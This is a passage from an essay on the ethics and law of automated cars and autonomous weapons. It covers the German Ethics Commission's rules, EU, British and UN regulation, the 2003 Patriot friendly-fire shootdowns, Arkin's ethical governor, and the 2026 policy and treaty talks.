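The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), chaired by the former Constitutional Court judge Udo Di Fabio, applied much of this reasoning to cars. It discussed almost the same choice between a cliff and children as Harari did a year later. A driver in that position can choose to risk his own life. The commission feared that if a programmer makes the choice for him, he no longer controls his own life when it matters most.

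In Rule 8 of its 2017 report, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving concluded that engineers can't program choices between one life and another so that they are "ethically unquestionable". According to the commission, a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully but doesn't necessarily deserve blame. A court makes that judgement afterwards, when it knows the circumstances, and the commission did not think anyone could turn it into a general instruction beforehand.

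This explains why a programmer can't use the driver's excuse, but the software will still do something at the cliff, and Rule 9 gives engineers some guidance on what that should be. They may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The rule also prohibits offsetting "victims against one another", although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't.

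A ban on offsetting victims seems to conflict with permission to reduce their number. The commission's explanation depends on what is known when the decision is made. The air force knows which people it will kill when it shoots at a plane, but nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers write software. A rule that lowers the danger for everyone is therefore in each person's interest, including those it later harms. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

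But the explanation works only if the software reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure", which it rarely will. Suppose that a rule of steering towards the smaller group lowers a passenger's yearly risk of death from 10 in a million to 6, and a pedestrian's from 10 to 9. Both are safer, but not equally, so the rule does not meet the commission's condition as worded. If the pedestrian's risk instead rises to 11, she has good reason to object even if total deaths fall.

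The commission also refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several once the emergency has begun. Its members couldn't agree on what a car should do when it is already going to hit somebody and can only change how many people it hits. They thought it might be reasonable to save as many people as possible, and asked for more research. They also didn't say how likely a death has to be before a manoeuvre counts as sacrificing someone. So an engineer could defend the third of the earlier trajectories, which put all the risk on C, as reducing injuries, while C could call it a sacrifice.

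The commission was clearer about responsibility. It held that much of the accountability shifts from drivers to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that make the rules. If a car kills someone, that remains a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it has taken every safety measure people could reasonably expect. The commission compared this with airbags, which occasionally kill people when they inflate improperly, although an airbag doesn't choose between people.

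In August 2017, the German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Parliament wrote part of them into section 1e of the Road Traffic Act in 2021. A car that drives without a human driver must have a system for avoiding accidents. If the system can't avoid all harm, it must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must apply, in translation, "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

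Section 1e leaves out the ban on offsetting victims, the permission to reduce their number and the protection for people who are not involved. The statute alone forbids a car from favouring a child over a pensioner, but doesn't specify whether it may favour five people over one. Because the section refers to endangering lives, it covers risks as well as certain deaths, but it doesn't specify how a 10 per cent risk to one person compares with a 2 per cent risk to each of five. The 2006 ruling doesn't settle these questions either, because it concerned soldiers whom the state orders to kill, while most driverless cars will belong to companies that the state only licenses.

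### European, British and United Nations rules

The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles repeats the German ban on weighing personal characteristics. It adds that a car may not rank its occupants' lives above those of people outside, and that it should take account of how vulnerable other road users are. A manufacturer therefore can't sell a car under this regulation on the promise that it will always save its passengers first. German law had been less clear on this point.

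| Rule | Personal characteristics | Number of people | Passengers and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| German commission, rule 9 | may not count | no offsetting, but general reduction may be justifiable | those who create the risk may not sacrifice those who don't |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e | may not count | no rule | no rule |
| EU regulation of 2022 | may not count | no rule | people outside may not rank below those inside |
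| British Act of 2024 | no rule | no rule | no rule |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles under which self-driving cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company must take responsibility for how each authorised car drives, and the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for what the car does while driving itself. The government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, after pilot services.

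The British standard is a sensible way to set a minimum level of skill, but it gives little guidance on whom to endanger. Careful drivers disagree about that, and courts have had little occasion to decide which choice was right because they make allowances for emergencies. How officials measure safety also matters. If they looked only at total deaths, they would approve a fleet that halved the total but killed more cyclists than human drivers do.

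Many countries apply United Nations Regulation 157 to cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways. In the regulation's model, a competent and careful human driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk when another car cuts in, and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving more generally and sent it for a vote in June. The draft also uses a competent and careful driver as its benchmark.

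AVhuman benchmark can excuse a machine for reacting as slowly as a person. In the earlier braking example, a car that reacted in 0.2 seconds stopped short of a child who stepped out 20 metres ahead. If regulators applied the model's 1.15-second reaction time to town streets, a car that reacted that slowly would hit her at about 41 km/h and still meet the standard. Her parents could point to the faster car as proof that a better design was possible, and the slower car's manufacturer would find it hard to answer that a person would have done no better.

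## Can weapons that fire within seconds follow the ethics of war?

Air-defence systems have been able to fire with almost no human involvement since the 1980s. The rules for using them come from just-war theory, a much older body of thought about when people may go to war and how they may fight. Thomas Aquinas, Hugo Grotius and others developed the theory, and governments later wrote much of it into law, most fully in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977). The United States hasn't ratified that treaty but accepts the three principles most relevant to these weapons.

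The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objects, and requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check the target, and to call off the attack if they find they were wrong about it.

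The principle of distinction sets a constraint, while proportionality requires weighing harms against benefits. Proportionality descends from the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harm as a side effect. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argued that not intending civilian deaths is too easy a standard for soldiers, and that they must also try to reduce those deaths, even at some risk to themselves.

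What precaution requires depends on the time available, and planners usually have months where a crew may have a minute.

### What a missile crew can do in a minute

Suppose a ballistic missile approaches a base at 1.5 kilometres per second, and radar first tracks it 75 kilometres away. The defenders want to destroy it 15 kilometres away, a point it will reach in 40 seconds. An interceptor that averages 1 kilometre per second needs 15 seconds to get there, so the crew has 25 seconds to work out what the object is and decide whether to fire. If twelve missiles arrive together, the crew has about two seconds for each.

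Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft to mistake for missiles. The Army's original guidance, in 1984, was to leave automatic mode off. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for semi-automatic mode, and the Army came out of the war trusting automatic mode.

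Hawley is an engineering psychologist who has worked with Patriot since the late 1970s. He thinks people are very bad at watching a screen for hours and then suddenly overruling a computer, which is what the automatic mode requires of them. An American general asked in 2004 how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When that minute comes, an operator who has only been watching must first work out what is going on.

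### Two allied aircraft

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, apparently heading for the battery. The computer identifies such missiles by their flight path and other features. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The investigators thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

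The battery also sent the aircraft an electronic query, known as "identification friend or foe" (IFF), and got no answer. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. All coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery didn't have it loaded. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was largely on its own, though people still decided to fire.

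The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A slower reaction would probably have saved two people, whereas a faster one can save a child who steps in front of a car. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)* reports the American finding that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

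Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before any launcher fired. On 2 April, under this arrangement, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference between radars had caused the system to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so readying a launcher made it fire. The interceptor found no missile, and its seeker picked out the Hornet instead.

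The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different official account, in which two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the centre then ordered the launch. Hawley also says an Army board recommended a reprimand, while the military's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. The two accounts of the order are harder to reconcile than the two statements about discipline, which can both be true because commanders can reject a board's recommendation.

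According to the official account, the operators grew more confident because each report seemed to confirm the others. That is reasonable only if the reports can go wrong independently. If two batteries each raise a false alarm in 1 case out of 100, independently of each other, both will be wrong in only 1 case out of 10,000. But if the same interference misleads both, they could be wrong together in nearly 1 case out of 100, and the second report adds almost no evidence.

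### Would a moral theory have saved the crews?

A utilitarian could give the Tornado's attackers a simple rule. Let $p$ be the probability that the object is a missile, $M$ the number of people it would kill and $A$ the number on board if it is an aircraft. The crew should fire if

$$pM > (1-p)A.$$

If a missile would kill ten people and the aircraft carries two, the crew should fire when $p$, the probability that the object is a missile, exceeds one in six, or about 17 per cent. A crew that trusts its computer will put $p$ close to 100 per cent and fire. But if only one in 50 of the objects that met the computer's criteria in this war was really a missile, $p$ is 2 per cent and the crew should wait. A Kantian who forbids any shot with more than a small chance of killing an innocent person would also have them wait.

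So the theories agree once the probability is right, but none of them provides it. In the last minute, the system misclassified the aircraft as a missile and the crew trusted it. The ban on attacking civilians wouldn't have helped either, because the dead were military airmen and the crew believed it was shooting at a missile. But the same kind of error can kill civilians. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence operators, examines the Patriot cases alongside three airliners that air defences shot down, over the Persian Gulf in 1988, Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020.

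The principles are more useful when applied to the preparations. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, as a heavy missile attack would require. During the invasion of Iraq, however, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, there may have been millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. If there were two million, an error rate of one in a million would produce two shootdowns.

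Someone who took precaution seriously before the war could have narrowed the criteria, loaded the missing codes and marked out safe corridors for returning aircraft. They probably didn't need a theory to see this. Hawley had warned in 1992 about relying on automation, and the Defense Science Board says many exercises had already exposed the poor performance of IFF, but people didn't act on what they knew.

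It is less clear what to do about the operators. The Defense Science Board recommended giving them more oversight and control of the system. Hawley agrees that crews should question the system, but he thinks it is unreasonable to expect them to supervise such a complex machine reliably. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He also thinks a massed missile attack requires a high level of automation. More operator control would probably have helped the Tornado, because the crew that fired on it had a minute and only one object to deal with, but it would do little for a crew with two seconds per missile.

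After a Patriot unit shot down the Hornet, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The rule protected aircraft, but Hawley points out that getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive. No more missiles came, so the restriction harmed no one.

### A governor for weapons

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks autonomous weapons could eventually behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers, though not perfectly. In the late 2000s, with US Army funding, his group at Georgia Tech built a prototype of what he calls an ethical governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out, and can block the attack.

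It holds two kinds of rules. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from orders for the mission, such as never to attack a hospital. Obligations come only from the orders, such as a requirement to attack enemy convoys. A permanent store contains the laws of war, and changing it requires authorisation by two people. The governor lets an attack go forward only if

$$\lambda \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \text{no prohibition applies} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{at least one obligation applies}.$$

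Here $\lambda$ is the system's certainty about what the target is, and $\tau$ is a threshold that people set before the mission. The last condition is stricter than the law because legality alone does not permit the weapon to fire.

The governor then limits the expected harm. It starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release point that would do the least damage to civilians and buildings without breaking a prohibition. A table sets the maximum harm allowed for each of five levels of military importance, from none at the lowest to a great deal at the highest. If the best release point would still cause too much harm, the governor tries less effective weapons, and it blocks the attack if none of them stays within the limit.

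The group tested this with a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor detects that they are in a cemetery, which counts as a protected cultural site, and blocks the attack. In another, an enemy convoy has stopped near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but may kill anyone in the taxi.

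One weakness of the procedure is that the governor stops at the first weapon whose harm is acceptable and never checks whether a weaker one would spare the taxi. In the group's invented figures, the bomb has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and can hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile has a 20 per cent chance and a radius of 20 feet. The drone carried four Hellfires, which together would have about a 59 per cent chance if their chances were independent. Someone who accepts Walzer's demand to try to reduce civilian deaths would at least want the governor to compare the bomb with the four missiles.

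Lack of information is a bigger obstacle than speed. At a microsecond for each release point, a computer could score 10,000 points for each of four weapons in 40 milliseconds. But the governor needs input that identifies the people at the funeral as soldiers and the ground as a cemetery, and that shows the taxi is there. Arkin's group assumed that a system could identify its targets accurately and report how certain each identification was.

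A governor on the Patriot battery would probably have let it fire. The computer had classified its target as a missile and received no friendly reply, no prohibition seemed to apply, and self-defence was permitted. Every check would have relied on the same mistaken classification. The harm table raises a separate problem, because proportionality requires someone to decide how many civilian deaths a military gain justifies. Arkin's group used hypothetical values in its table, and no theory it cites would let an officer calculate the real ones.

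### Frightened soldiers and fearless machines

Arkin's main argument is that a machine has to behave better in war than soldiers actually do, but needn't be perfect. Soldiers get frightened, angry and tired, and some commit crimes. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. A machine has no desire for revenge, and because it doesn't have to protect itself, it can hold its fire until the target is certain.

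The Tornado case supports part of this. The Patriot crew that shot it down fired in self-defence, and a battery with nobody in it could have waited without risking a crew. But Patriot's job was to protect troops on the ground. A machine that guards people has to take account of danger to them, so it has the same reason to fire early as a frightened crew.

Arkin recommends such weapons only for narrow missions, such as guarding a demilitarised zone. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who opposes them, agrees in *Robots and Respect* that narrow missions would make it much easier to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. He objects that Arkin's comparison of machines with human soldiers depends on an essentially consequentialist view of ethics. If soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians and machines would wrongly kill six, a consequentialist prefers the machines. Someone who thinks every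 civilian has a right not to be attacked can answer that doing better than bad soldiers doesn't make the six deaths permissible. This is true, but they still have to explain why it is better to send soldiers who would violate ten people's rights.

Many opponents think that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates that person's dignity, regardless of how many lives are saved or lost, because the machine can't understand what it is to take a life and so handles the victim as an object to be sorted. Germany's highest court said something similar about the state's treatment of passengers in a hijacked aircraft. Sparrow bases his version of the argument on Thomas Nagel's idea that even enemies owe each other a kind of personal respect. He concedes that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but thinks it is strong enough to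 justify a ban.

Defenders reply that a soldier killed by a shell from 20 kilometres away also dies without anyone having considered him as an individual, and few people think artillery violates dignity. Opponents can say that the gunners at least chose where to aim, but commanders also choose where and when to switch on an autonomous weapon, so the difference is one of degree. I think the dignity objection is strongest against a weapon that searches a large area for days and picks out individuals. It doesn't apply to shooting down a missile, which has nobody on board. Patriot endangered the Tornado's crew because it misidentified their aircraft.

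Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a different objection in "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015). One of their arguments relies on the claim that nobody can write moral judgement down as rules. In the other, they grant that a machine might choose exactly as a good soldier would, or better, but argue that its choices would still be morally deficient in one respect, because it couldn't make them for the right reasons.

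One of their examples is a man who joins the army because he wants to kill members of an ethnic group he hates, but who happens to shoot only legitimate targets. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to fight, even though he breaks no rule. A soldier who is indifferent to human life and kills only because he has orders is also troubling. An autonomous weapon resembles this second soldier because it acts without moral reasons.

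The comparison with the racist is weak because his motive is bad and a machine has none, and because people also worry that he will break the rules once nobody is watching. The indifferent soldier is a better comparison, but armies don't normally ask why a conscript obeys a lawful order. Michael Robillard, in "No Such Thing as Killer Robots" (2018), argues much as Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld did about cars that the decision really belongs to the people who designed and deployed the machine, who can have good or bad reasons. As with cars, this is less convincing when a trained network picks out people its designers never described.

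Even if Purves, Jenkins and Strawser are right, their objection is one moral consideration among several. A civilian who survives because a machine held its fire has little reason to complain that it did so without compassion. The objection would justify choosing human soldiers over equally accurate machines, but it seems unlikely to justify many extra deaths.

### Rules and talks in late 2026

American policy loosens its approval rules for some weapons that must act quickly. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. The directive exempts some human-supervised systems from that approval, including those that defend manned bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they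 target objects and not people. Patriot's automatic mode fits that description when it fires at missiles.

The Pentagon has since moved towards more automation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", though Hawley found that people are very bad at monitoring. It also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That doesn't strictly conflict with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice rather than a possible future.

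*Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June, President Trump directed the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

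The definition of an autonomous weapon also matters for the international talks. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the coalition Stop Killer Robots use the term for systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. That covers a Patriot battery in automatic mode as well as a drone that hunts individuals. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the three groups ask governments to ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest.

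No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that the convention's group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report lists elements for a possible agreement but doesn't settle what legal form the agreement should take.

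The convention's 128 member states were due to decide what to do with it at a conference in Geneva on 16–20 November. The campaigners wanted them to authorise a year of negotiations on a binding protocol, but the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block that. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restricting where, when and against which targets other autonomous weapons may operate. Under such a treaty, a Patriot battery could still fire automatically at missiles, but its users would have to limit the automatic mode to places and times where friendly aircraft are unlikely to appear.
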